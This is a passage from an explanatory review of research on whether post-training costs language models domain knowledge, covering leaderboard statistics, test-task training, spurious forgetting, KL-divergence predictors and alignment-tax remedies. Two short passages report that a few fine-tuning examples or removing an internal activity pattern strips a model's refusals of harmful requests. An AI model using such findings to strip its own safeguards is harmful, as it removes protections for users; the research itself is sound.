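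For example, the researchers compared Yi-1.5, an open model family from the Chinese company 01.AI, with its chat version. The chat models were clearly better at following instructions but differed little in the other three skills. The researchers suggest that tuning may even have helped slightly with maths, whereas the earlier work found a negative effect on reasoning.

Evidence from one family can't overturn Sloth's mixed result. The two studies also aren't independent, because the first study's five authors all worked on the second and much of the data is the same. With 285 models in 170 families, many intercepts must be estimated from only one or two models, so they reflect anything unusual about those models.

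The estimated effects of size and data are more informative:

| Skill | Effect of log size | Effect of log tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Of the four skills, instruction following depends least on pretraining data and model size, so when two assistants differ in it, post-training is a likely cause. When they differ in a skill that grows quickly with scale, size or pretraining data could easily explain the gap. The four skills don't include legal or medical knowledge, but scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro were strongly related to the logic and language skill.

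Both studies assume that model size and data have the same effects on base and tuned models. Cai and colleagues suggest letting these effects differ between families in future work, because a tuned model may gain more or less from extra parameters than its base model does.

### Results from more than 4,000 leaderboard models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,287 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face. The submissions date from 13 March 2025 or earlier, so even the newest are more than a year and a half old. The newest model families highlighted in the other two studies, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, came out in 2024. Most of these models predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about recent reasoning models.

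The leaderboard used six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, the hardest problems in MATH, expert science questions (GPQA), MMLU-Pro, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories such as murder mysteries. Hardy and colleagues first divided the variation in scores among several sources. "Contributor" mostly means whoever submitted the model, and "type" means its category of post-training or other adaptation. The figures in the second column also account for model size.

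| Source of variation | Share of variance | Share with size included |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Type | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Benchmark and type together | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Architecture, contributor and type together | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Other combinations | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% | 11.3% |

The benchmark share is large because some tests are harder than others. The type share, 1.9%, measures how much types of model differ in their average score across all six tests. A trade-off would appear in the share for the combination of benchmark and type, which measures how much a type's relative performance varies from test to test. That share is 4.9%, more than twice the type share. Post-training is therefore associated more with which tests a model does relatively well on than with its average score, though the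 4.9% doesn't show which skills rise or fall.

These figures probably miss some of the effect of post-training. Two chat models can have very different recipes, and the analysis would count much of that difference under "contributor". That category also includes differences in pretraining data and even in how well people documented their models.

### How reliable the effect of size is

Controlling for size would be easy if a tenfold increase in parameters always added the same number of points. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistent the effect is:

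$$R=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\tau^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average effect of size, and $\tau^2$ is how much that effect varies between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types. An $R$ near 1 means that size has nearly the same effect everywhere. For raw leaderboard scores, $R$ was 0.53, so if a tenfold larger model gained 10 points on average, the gain would typically vary by about 9 points from one setting to another. Subtracting the same allowance for size from every raw score is therefore a poor correction.

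The effect was much more consistent for a general ability estimated from all six benchmarks together, with an $R$ of 0.97. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second measures variation across repeated samples of test questions. Still, size seems to predict general ability much better than it predicts any particular score.

Post-training type alone accounted for only 3% of the variation in how much size affected raw scores. This gives some support to Sloth's assumption that base and tuned models benefit similarly from scale.

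### Opposite effects on IFEval and MuSR

Finally, Hardy and colleagues estimated how each label on the leaderboard related to general ability and to a separate ability for each benchmark, which is whatever the benchmark's questions have in common beyond general ability. The units are roughly standard deviations, and the brackets give the reliability of each estimate.

| Leaderboard label | General ability | IFEval | MuSR | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
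|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template or instruction tuning | −0.22 (0.86) | +1.82 (0.99) | −1.03 (0.47) | −0.66 (0.44) | +0.08 (0.19) |
| Chat model (RLHF, DPO and similar) | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | +0.52 (0.36) | +0.42 (0.37) | −0.31 (0.14) |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | +0.70 (0.80) | +0.14 (0.21) | −0.40 (0.35) |

In the first row, instruction following is much higher and story-based reasoning is lower, which the researchers suggest could be an alignment tax. The evidence for lower reasoning is weaker, however. The IFEval estimate for instruction following hardly changed between repeated fits, but the MuSR estimate for reasoning had a reliability of 0.47, which means it varied by about as much as its own size.

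One model can have both of the labels in the first two rows, so the second row does not necessarily contradict the first, even though the label for chat models goes with lower instruction following and higher MuSR. The pretrained-only models have similar values to those in the second row. Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives a rough contrast between base and chat models of +1.84 for IFEval, −1.21 for MuSR, −0.38 for GPQA, +0.17 for MMLU-Pro and −0.08 for general ability. This assumes that the effects of the labels add up.

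On these figures, chat models are better at following instructions and perhaps worse at reasoning over stories, which MuSR tests. MuSR requires no specialised knowledge, so it is a poor substitute for a test of domain depth. MMLU-Pro, the benchmark in the set that covers law and health, shows no sign of a drop, although its estimates have low reliability (0.14 to 0.35).

Hardy and colleagues warn against reading any of these estimates as causal. Many submissions are variants of the same few base models, and the labels come from records of unknown quality. A chat-template label may also partly reflect how someone ran the test rather than how the model was trained. The paper's discussion also doesn't always match its results. It describes a small negative effect of model size on the separate MuSR ability, but the table lists a very unreliable effect of +0.04 (reliability 0.07).

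The analysis is more useful as a warning about leaderboard rankings. Only one model in the top 1% by reported average was also in the top 1% by general ability.

### Training data that resembles the test

None of these statistical models directly measures how much each language model was trained on the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies this problem and distinguishes it from leaked test questions. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions has an advantage on MMLU even if it never saw an MMLU question.

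They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using this formula (in slightly changed notation):

$$A=a\,\max(0,\ \log C-c)+\delta N+r$$

$A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $C$ is pretraining compute, which is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model does no better than guessing until $\log C$ reaches $c$, after which its accuracy rises with $\log C$ at rate $a$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\delta$ is the newer models' accuracy advantage at equal compute.

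Compute is a better control here than parameter count alone. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens. The two took similar amounts of compute to train.

At equal compute, newer models scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on grade-school maths. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for the maths test. Afterwards, there was no clear difference between newer and older models.

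They also reproduced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only some of the older models on this data, which gave those models a lead over the rest much like the newer models' lead. The lead disappeared when they fine-tuned both groups further.

Training the models equally might have hidden a real difference. With 600,000 maths problems, the older models could have learned some maths as well as the format. Some of the models also got worse at first, so the researchers trained them at a lower learning rate. To check whether the learning rate mattered, they gave newer models the best of several rates and kept the original rates for older models. The estimated difference on MMLU moved by 1 point, from −0.5 to +0.5.

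A test without any fine-tuning is more convincing. The usual MMLU prompt lists four options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead gave only the question and took the option the model rated the most likely continuation, the newer models no longer had a clear lead. On two other tests that normally use this second method, the newer models had no clear lead either, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options. The newer models were mainly better at multiple choice and didn't necessarily know more.

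The same could be true of base B's 8-point lead in law. If base B's training data included many multiple-choice questions, it might know no more law than base A. A skill intercept would absorb this advantage too.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this kind of distortion between real model families. Before the equal fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and no Pythia model beat guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute in much the same way. Results were similar for 36 instruction and chat models, so comparing finished assistants doesn't avoid the problem.

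### Giving every model the same preparation

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) turns this correction into a general method in which every model gets the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before being tested on it. Part of the reason, according to Zhang's (2026) summary of the work, is that model rankings differ considerably between benchmarks. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. When such rankings suggest that a model traded maths for common sense, the pattern may just be ordinary disagreement between tests.

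The reinforcement-learning practice that Wang and Heckel gave to models is a version of the same idea that needs only one labelled example. It raised the correlation between model rankings on two maths tests from 0.58 to 0.91. It also removed most of the difference between a small Llama model and a version trained on maths:

| Competition maths (MATH-500) | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
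| Base Llama 3.2 3B, with extra maths pretraining | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

A score of 0.6 can hardly reflect the base model's knowledge of maths if brief practice raises it to 40.5. But the scores before practice come from other researchers' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves. The trained version's score fell by 3.7 points, which may be because the test procedures differed. That difference could also explain part of why the gap narrowed, both here and in their main comparison.

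Practice can also help specialised assistants. It raised the score of MedGemma 4B, Google's medically tuned model, from 69.4% to 86% on a diagnosis test. A hospital that compared it with a general model without this practice could therefore underestimate it. But the method has risks. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled example and rewarded only the most common answer, a small Qwen model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

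Giving every model the same tuning before a test might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmark competition as a game between developers. Under current rules, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. With equal tuning, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

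### Instruction data in base models

A base model may already have had some of the training that researchers attribute to post-training when they compare models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as models whose developers put instruction data into pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering.

If pretraining included instruction data, comparing a base model with its chat version can understate both the gain in instruction following and the loss of domain depth. Suppose this data had raised base A's instruction-following score from 15 to 30 and lowered its law score from 62 to 60. Comparing base A with chat A would show a gain of 45 points and a loss of 3, but the full effect of instruction data would be a gain of 60 and a loss of 5.

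Developers can also shape the benchmark profile without using any instructions. Gemma's and Llama 3's developers chose their pretraining mixes through experiments that compared the benchmark scores of models trained on different mixes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which compares 10 million web documents with examples from chosen benchmarks, then trains a classifier to find similar documents in a pool more than a thousand times as large. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the test examples, so the method isn't the same as copying the questions. Two base models of equal size could therefore have different strengths because their developers chose different target tests.

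### Selective release and undisclosed recipes

Developers train many candidate models and release only some of them. This can create the appearance of a trade-off even if there was none during training. Suppose a quarter of a company's candidates are good at both law and instruction following, a quarter only at law, a quarter only at instruction following, and a quarter at neither, so the two skills are unrelated.

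If the company discards only the models that are bad at both law and following instructions, every released model that is bad at following instructions is good at law. Only half of those that are good at following instructions are also good at law. The two skills would therefore appear to conflict to anyone studying the released models.

Selection can also hide a real loss. If developers test for legal knowledge, they might never release a model whose recipe badly damaged it, but they would still release one with a loss in a field that nobody checks. Comparing each released model with its own base model avoids the false trade-off between families, but leaves out the recipes that developers discarded.

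Outsiders often can't correct for these problems because they don't know what the training involved. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most models have no public statistics on how much their training data overlap with the tests. Other researchers can't measure the overlap directly without access to the data. They can also learn very little about how a model was trained from a leaderboard label such as "chat model".

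Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly addressed this problem by fine-tuning every model equally. They couldn't observe how much test-like training each model had already received, but they could give every model enough to make the earlier differences matter less. This method adjusts for familiarity with a test, but it can't show how an unknown post-training recipe affected a model's knowledge of law.

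### Crossing base models with recipes

In the invented example, each company used its own recipe on its own base model, so half of the useful comparisons are missing. Each cell gives the change in law, then the change in instruction following:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | −3 / +45 | Unknown |
| Base B | Unknown | −2 / +35 |

Suppose recipe A lowers base B's law score by 2 points and recipe B lowers base A's by 3. Base A then loses 3 points and base B loses 2 with either recipe, so the base model explains the difference in losses. If recipe A instead lowers base B's score by 3 and recipe B lowers base A's by 2, the recipe explains the difference.

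With more models and recipes, the change for base model $b$ under recipe $r$ can be written as:

$$\Delta_{br}=\mu+p_b+q_r+m_{br}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change, $p_b$ is the part due to the base model, and $q_r$ is the part due to the recipe. The term $m_{br}$ is any extra effect of combining that base model with that recipe, such as when a recipe harms only small models, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between training runs. Without repeated runs, $m_{br}$ and $\varepsilon$ are impossible to tell apart.

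A reasonable experiment would use four base models, covering two sizes and two pretraining mixes that contain no instruction data. Researchers would train separate copies of each model with instruction tuning alone, instruction tuning and RLHF, or instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A fourth copy would get the same amount of further training on ordinary text, because any extra training can change scores. Repeating each combination three times would make 48 runs.

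Before training starts, the researchers should choose tests of law, clinical calculation, recall of uncommon facts and instruction following. Every model, including the original base models, would get the same questions in both plain text and chat format, with the same examples and number of attempts. The researchers could then repeat the tests after giving every model the same brief training on similar tasks.

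If post-training in general reduces domain depth, law and medicine scores should fall under the three recipes but not under the ordinary-text control for most of the base models. To test for a trade-off between depth and instruction following, the researchers would also need to vary the amount of instruction-following data while keeping the rest of a recipe fixed. If there is a trade-off, depth should fall further as that amount rises.

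Several studies have carried out parts of this experiment. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues came closest by training 12 base models on a range of instruction datasets, but their models were all of similar size and they studied only supervised training. *CapTrack* compared instruction tuning and DPO on the same seven models using matched amounts of data, but it started from models that had already been trained as assistants.

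Wang and Heckel come closest to matching elicitation. They tested five ways of training Qwen2.5-Math at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and gave the base models and all the trained versions the same practice. The experiment covered only maths, so it can't show whether the same recipes changed legal knowledge or instruction following.

A well-funded university group could afford the supervised part of a crossed experiment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to fine-tune all their models and about 400 hours to test them. Reinforcement learning would cost more per run because the model has to generate new answers throughout training.

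## Why a score falls after post-training

A base model may calculate a patient's creatinine clearance correctly while the model tuned from it gets the same question wrong. Training may have overwritten the weights that held the formula, but at least three other explanations leave the formula intact. The tuned model may treat the prompt as a different kind of task. Its outputs may have become narrower, so it always uses one method where it used to alternate between two. Or it may have declined to answer, or given the right number in a reply that the grading program couldn't read.

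Each of the four causes would produce different evidence. If the model has lost the formula, no prompt will bring it back, and the right answer will be about as rare in a thousand samples as it would be for a model that never learned it. If the model misreads the task, a different prompt should restore the score. If its outputs have narrowed, the right answer should still appear occasionally. If the grader is at fault, someone who reads the existing replies will find correct answers among them.

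### Reading the prompt as a different task

A language model has no setting that records which task it is doing, but its output probabilities can behave like a mixture of several tasks:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $t$ is a task the prompt might call for. The term $p(t\mid x)$ is how strongly the model treats the prompt as calling for that task, and $p(y\mid x,t)$ is how likely it would be to give that answer if it were certain of the task.

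Suppose a base model is given the unfinished sentence "The maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult is". It has a 0.6 probability of continuing the text and a 0.4 probability of replying to a user. It gives the right dose 90% of the time when it continues the text, but only 20% of the time when it replies to a user, because it then usually recommends seeing a pharmacist. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. If post-training lowers the probability of continuing the text to 0.1, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27%, although the model is as good at each task as before.

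Overwriting could produce the same score. If the model still assigns a probability of 0.6 to continuing the text but is now right only 32% of the time when it does, its accuracy is also 27%. We can distinguish the two cases with a better prompt. Suppose a few completed sentences about other drugs raise the probability of continuing to 0.95 in both models. The model that misidentified the task now scores about 87%, and the one with damaged knowledge scores 31%.

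Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) explain forgetting through this kind of inference in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite it for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Such a recovery is strong evidence that an ability survived, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it didn't, since an untried prompt might work. Still, the tuned versions of Gemma 3 scored lower than their base models even on matching unfinished sentences, so misreading the task probably doesn't fully explain their lower scores.

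### Hidden facts and erased facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, so they could control exactly what it knew. They then taught it to answer questions about those people. When they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 updates.

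The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints saved during those 150 updates, and to 96% for the one saved at the end of the new training. Retraining on one half couldn't have taught the model the answers to the other, so it still had almost all of the facts but had been unable to retrieve them. The last few points of lost accuracy may reflect facts that were erased.

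The example from safety training is less convincing. Ten training examples cut Llama 2 7B Chat's resistance to harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten example refusals brought it back to about 99%. Refusals are so similar that ten of them might have taught the model to refuse from scratch.

Palit and colleagues worked out one way that facts can become hidden. In their simplified memory, each fact has a key, which represents what the question is about:

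$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

In each fact's key, $\mu$ is the part that all facts share, $e_i$ is the part specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the facts share. Training on a new fact also moves the model's internal representation of every old fact, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the old and new keys. That overlap is about $\alpha$ for every pair, so if the new answers all come from one group, the old facts all shift towards that group together.

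For example, suppose the correct answer to an old question is Boston, and the model scores Boston 5, Denver 3 and Lyon 2. If the new facts all have answers in Lyon's group and the shift adds 4 to that group, Lyon now has the highest score, 6. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so subtracting the shift makes Boston the top answer again.

In small networks trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shift removed the sudden collapse and left only a slow decline. The researchers then trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts, and its recall of facts it already knew dropped sharply. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact and is much closer to erasure. However, this result comes from one small model learning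 new facts, so the balance between hiding and erasure could be different when a model learns to follow instructions.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a case closer to ordinary post-training. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Qwen3 8B scored 56.5 as a base model and 47.4 as an assistant. One pass of further training raised the assistant's score to 53.9 with invented news stories and to 53.5 with biomedical documents. Neither dataset could plausibly have retaught the reasoning, so much of the loss probably came from how the assistant approached the test. The further training helped less on MMLU-Pro, where the base model scored 47.4 and the assistant 34.7. The biomedical documents raised the assistant's score to 37.5, but the news stories lowered it to 26.9.

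### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for something that predicts how large a loss of either kind will be. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with many runs of both SFT and reinforcement learning under different settings. They then tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. The models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task and kept nearly all of their earlier scores. SFT produced similar gains only with substantial losses on the benchmarks, especially when the new task was maths.

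The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model, and $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. Developers can calculate $D$ during training without listing every old skill they want to keep.

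Shenfeld and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small image network. They trained it to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. A curve based on $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved and 52–55% for changes in internal activity. For the language models, $D$ explained 71%.

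Training on a model's own samples tends to keep $D$ small because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a dosing problem correctly with numbered steps 40% of the time, correctly with a bare formula 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Rewarding correct answers can bring it to 80% numbered steps and 20% bare formula, which keeps the original ratio. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is log 2, or about 0.7. If the reference answers for SFT all use the bare formula, a model that learns to copy them perfectly is also always right, but its divergence from the old model is log 10, or about 2.3.

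This example uses the divergence in the opposite order from $D$. So does Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that reinforcement learning finds the nearest fully correct model under certain conditions. The order makes little practical difference here, since the reversed measure still explained 93% of forgetting in the image network.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT both in training on the model's own answers and in penalising wrong ones, so the researchers tested the two features separately on chemistry. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning did. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from other sources behaved like SFT. In the image network, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on the final model's KL divergence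 rather than on the algorithm used to train it.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Turning off the KL penalty usually made little difference to how much reinforcement learning forgot. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused considerable forgetting when the answers were collected once, from the starting model, but much less when new answers were collected before each pass through the data. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed set makes the model copy those particular answers, which moves it further from the starting model than training on the full range of its own correct answers would.

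### Challenges to the KL account

According to *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), when a model has fully learned a task, any later rise in its loss on that task equals the KL divergence between its old and new predictions there. Forgetting is therefore linked almost by definition to drift in the model's predictions on old tasks. *RL's Razor* makes the surprising claim that drift on the new task also predicts forgetting well.

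Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this should hold only when the new task resembles the old ones. They trained a 4B Qwen model that handles images on five tasks in a row, from medical pictures to financial charts. To measure forgetting, they compared accuracy on each task right after training on it with accuracy at the end of the sequence. The average drop was 22 points with SFT, and 11 and 14 points with two common forms of reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues also say that *RL's Razor* attributes reduced forgetting to the KL penalty in the training objective, but this is wrong, because Shenfeld and colleagues left that penalty out.

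Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their reinforcement-learning model kept more of its earlier skills than their SFT model, even though its KL divergence was larger. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on for chemistry questions, compared with 52% after SFT. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model instead of the original. Both choices make the result hard to compare with the earlier one, and it comes from a single 3B model.

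Training a model on its own outputs doesn't always prevent it from losing other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model by making random changes to its weights and favouring those that produced the best-scoring answers. The model learned a number puzzle nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning, but lost about 10% on a common-sense test that ordinary reinforcement learning left intact. In the experiments with news stories, having each model rephrase the stories before training on them didn't reliably help. Qwen3 8B's IFEval score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 with the original stories and to 49.9 with its own rephrasings. A model can rephrase a story and still assign its content a very low probability.

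The KL divergence seems to be a useful warning sign, but not a law. It also can't show whether a lost ability is hidden or erased. Shenfeld and colleagues started from a finished assistant, so they didn't test how well the divergence predicts losses when a base model is turned into an assistant.

### Does tuning teach mainly style?

If post-training changes only how a model presents what it knows, most losses should be recoverable. Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar view of post-training, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in their work on LIMA, which used 1,000 training examples. They hypothesized that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

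*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists three kinds of support for the hypothesis. Developers can adapt a base model to complex tasks with a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or just a well-designed prompt. The paper also argues that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague, so supporters and critics often test different claims.

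The evidence that post-training changes more than style is strongest for reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the superficial part of what alignment had taught their tuned versions. This made them safer and less toxic, but they still scored below their tuned versions on grade-school maths and TruthfulQA. Post-training also raised Qwen3 8B's score on hard maths problems from 26.9 to 79.7. Some of that gain may come from the model doing more often what the base model could already do occasionally, but style probably doesn't explain all of it.

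The hypothesis is mainly about what tuning adds, so it gives less assurance than it first seems to that tuning leaves existing knowledge intact. Training examples that teach only politeness still change weights that also store facts about drugs.

### Where base and tuned models store facts

Looking inside the models gives a more direct comparison. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave base and tuned models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They recorded the model's internal activity on the true statement, then ran the false one again with one piece of that activity copied in. If the copied piece pushed the answer from "false" towards "true", that point in the network carried information about the fact.

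Repeating this at every layer and word maps where the information is. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying the base model's activity into the tuned model almost always worked as well, so the tuned model could still use the old representations. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training also created new ones.

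Post-training changed refusals much more. Du and colleagues found a pattern of activity in the tuned Llama that controlled whether it refused, and removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. When they instead removed the corresponding pattern found in the base model, the tuned model still refused 95% of those requests. Post-training can therefore change which requests a model refuses without much changing how it stores facts.

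This is good evidence against wholesale overwriting of common facts, but not against the loss of obscure ones. The statements were simple, and the model only had to recognise facts, not produce them. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences. Even identical maps would show only that the models store facts in the same places, not that every fact is still there.

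### Tests that tell the explanations apart

No single test separates all four explanations, but a series of them can. The table shows what each test should find if only one explanation is true:

| Test | Overwritten | Task misread | Outputs narrower | Grader at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the same replies by hand | Still wrong | Mostly still wrong | Still wrong | Score recovers |
| Change the prompt or add worked examples | Still wrong | Score recovers | May recover if the prompt starts another method | May recover |
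| Take hundreds of samples | Right answer no more common than a guess | Right answer appears when the model reads the task correctly | Right answer appears, but rarely | Right answer common in a form the grader rejects |
| Retrain briefly on other questions | Still wrong | Score recovers | May recover | Score recovers |
| Probe internal activity | Fact not detectable | Fact detectable | Fact detectable | Fact detectable |

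Regrading should come first because it doesn't require running the model again. Even hundreds of samples can miss a correct dose that the model rarely gives, so for short answers it's better to calculate the probability of the right answer directly, allowing for different ways of writing it.

The retraining questions must not contain the missing facts or anything that implies them. Retraining on dosing questions about other drugs is fine, but a question about a tested drug under its brand name would reveal the answer. Adding invented drugs to the test is a useful control, because if scores rise on those too, the model has become better at guessing.

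A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity, such as whether a stated dose is correct. With enough training, a probe can learn the subject instead of reading the information from the model, so researchers should train it on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one. Du and colleagues did this with true and false statements about cities. The base model's probe was right 95.9% of the time on the tuned Llama, slightly better than a probe trained on the tuned model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it.

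A drop in score can have several causes. Suppose a base model scores 70 on dosing questions and its tuned version scores 58. Regrading by hand recovers 3 points, worked examples recover 4 more, and brief retraining on other drugs recovers another 3. The remaining 2 points might be erased knowledge. But the base model needs the same treatment, and if that raises its score to 74, the unexplained gap is 6 points.

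## Whether the losses can be avoided

Post-training may lower a model's medical score because the training recipe is poor, not because gains in other abilities require the loss. To show a trade-off, researchers would need to compare the best recipes available.

### What would show a real trade-off

Suppose researchers start many recipes from the same base model with the same training budget. Recipe $r$ produces a model with an instruction-following score $I(r)$ and a domain-depth score $D(r)$. The frontier is the best depth available at each level of instruction following:

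$$F(x)=\max_r\{D(r) : I(r)\ge x\}$$

$F$ can't rise as $x$ rises, because a stricter requirement only rules recipes out. Instruction following can improve without losing depth where $F$ is flat, but the two skills conflict where it falls.

For example, suppose a base model scores 20 on instruction following and 60 on drug dosing, and the usual training recipe takes it to 75 and 55. If a new recipe reaches 78 and 61, the usual recipe was inefficient and its 5-point loss in dosing was avoidable. But if every recipe that reaches 85 on instruction following scores 58 or less on dosing, there is still a trade-off at higher levels of instruction following.

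A remedy that brings the model to 50 and 59 is much weaker evidence that the losses can be avoided. It recovers some dosing ability by giving up instruction following, and stopping the training early might have done the same.

A measured frontier is only a lower limit on what is possible, because trying more recipes can raise it but never lower it.

### Comparing remedies on a 3B model

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared remedies for these losses on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama that they chose partly because its pretraining data are public. They first instruction-tuned the model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

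The researchers mainly used a simple form of RLHF called rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model on those picks.

As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on a group of common-sense and school-exam questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only that group early in training would have seen no loss.

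The researchers then tried to reduce the losses:

| Remedy | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep a model from partway through training | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| Weight penalty | Penalise movement away from the starting weights | Two kinds, five strengths each |
| LoRA | Train only a small set of added weights | Several sizes |
| Distillation | Penalise changes in the output probabilities | Three strengths |
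| Replay | Mix in pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the alignment data |
| KL penalty (with PPO) | Subtract drift from the reward | Three strengths |
| Model averaging | Mix the weights from before and after RLHF | From all old to all new |

Model averaging needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF and $\theta$ is the model after it, each weight in the new model is:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

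If a weight was 0.30 before RLHF and 0.40 afterwards, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes it 0.35.

The remedies generally reduced the losses but also reduced the reward. Plotting reward against test score at different strengths gives a curve for each remedy, and the curve for averaging was above nearly all the others. The paper gives these results as graphs, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Averaging was also easier to tune, since trying another value of $\alpha$ takes minutes, while trying another penalty strength requires a new training run.

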